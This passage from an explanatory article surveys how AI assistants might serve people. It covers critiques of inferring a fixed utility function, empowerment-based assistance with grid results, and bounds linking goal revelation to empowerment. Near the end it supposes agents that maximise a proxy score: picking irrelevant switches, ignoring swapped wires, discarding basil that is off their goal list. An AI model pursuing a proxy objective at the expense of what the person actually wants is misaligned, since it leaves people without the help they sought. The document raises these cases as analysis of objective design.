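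Suppose someone can't decide between a job that would let her care for her father and one that would let her do important research. If she valued them exactly equally, a slightly higher salary for either would settle the matter. If it doesn't, she neither values them equally nor prefers one to the other. A Boltzmann model can't represent this. If she chooses each job half the time, the model assigns them equal value. If the higher salary doesn't change how often she chooses each job, the fitted model implies that she doesn't care about money or that she chooses at random.

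In an assistance game, the assistant may be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but it assumes she has one. Spizzirri also argues that choices can't show what someone ought to want. The same choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding.

A defender could drop the single scale and keep every option that no other option beats on every value. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement but says the agent must still pick one option. To do that, it has to weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask the person each time, and asking becomes impractical when there are many decisions. For small choices, though, picking arbitrarily among options the person can't rank may be acceptable, since she would have to do the same.

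Another proposal is to learn how she wants to resolve conflicts between her values. The objection is that these higher-level preferences can conflict too, so the same problem recurs. The agent could also keep updating its estimate as she changes. Spizzirri considers this the right direction, but says current systems only replace one fixed target with a newer one.

The most convincing reply is to limit what θ has to describe. Spizzirri grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor. An agent choosing between soup and a sandwich doesn't need to know how its user weighs mercy against liberty. The objection matters much more for an assistant that manages someone's career or acts for long periods without supervision. Even there, it is a philosophical argument that depends on Berlin being right, and Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed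 specification must fail.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An agent could avoid these problems by not inferring a goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose in *AvE* that the agent should instead increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect what happens next. When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of future states she can reach, so someone who can reach eight has 3 bits of empowerment. If heavy boxes block a corridor, the agent clears a path and lets her decide where to go.

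Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference on a simulated grid. The human started in the centre, with a heavy block on each side that only the agent could move. The results cover 100 random goals, and the step counts include only successful attempts:

| What the agent does | Human reaches the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
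| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the agent put a block on top of the true goal. The human then only waited beside it, so the agent never learned that it had made a mistake. An agent that increases her empowerment would move the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. In a separate study, a measure based on empowerment that takes less computation helped real people land a simulated spacecraft more often. But when the agent had a short, correct list of possible goals, the human reached the goal in about half as many steps with inference as with empowerment.

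### Influence, revelation and getting what you want

Being able to affect many things isn't the same as being able to get what you want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two through goal revelation. This is the average number of bits that an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

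floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

The floor depends on how likely the person would be to reach each possible goal if she pursued it. If she usually gets what she is after, an observer can usually identify her goal from the result. Suppose there are N equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies two of them, and she fails with average probability e. In the simplest version, the floor is

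log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With four goals and a 10% failure rate, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits, out of a possible 2.

The reverse doesn't hold. In one example, the person has four possible goals and three steps. The agent can give her a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, or an interface that lets her reach any of them:

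| What the agent provides | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals she can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven irrelevant switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | none |
| Working interface | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | all four |

An agent that only maximised empowerment would choose the switches.

Maximising revelation can fail too, which matters more for queries by action. Suppose the person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires so that each request delivers the other goal, she never gets what she wants, but revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal just as well. An agent rewarded only for information earns the same reward from both interfaces, so a bonus for information must stay secondary to a reward for the result.

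Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random one-step situations that excluded both problems. The situation with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in only 58% of the sets they compared. They disclose that the AI model Claude did the derivations and drafted the text, and that they used AI models to look for errors. The small examples are easy to check by hand, but the general proofs would benefit from independent review.

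They don't recommend any of the three measures as a safe objective on its own. Rewarding the agent for the person's ability to reach her goals avoids both the useless switches and the swapped wires, but it requires a list of possible goals. If pesto isn't on that list, the agent could throw away the basil without lowering its score.
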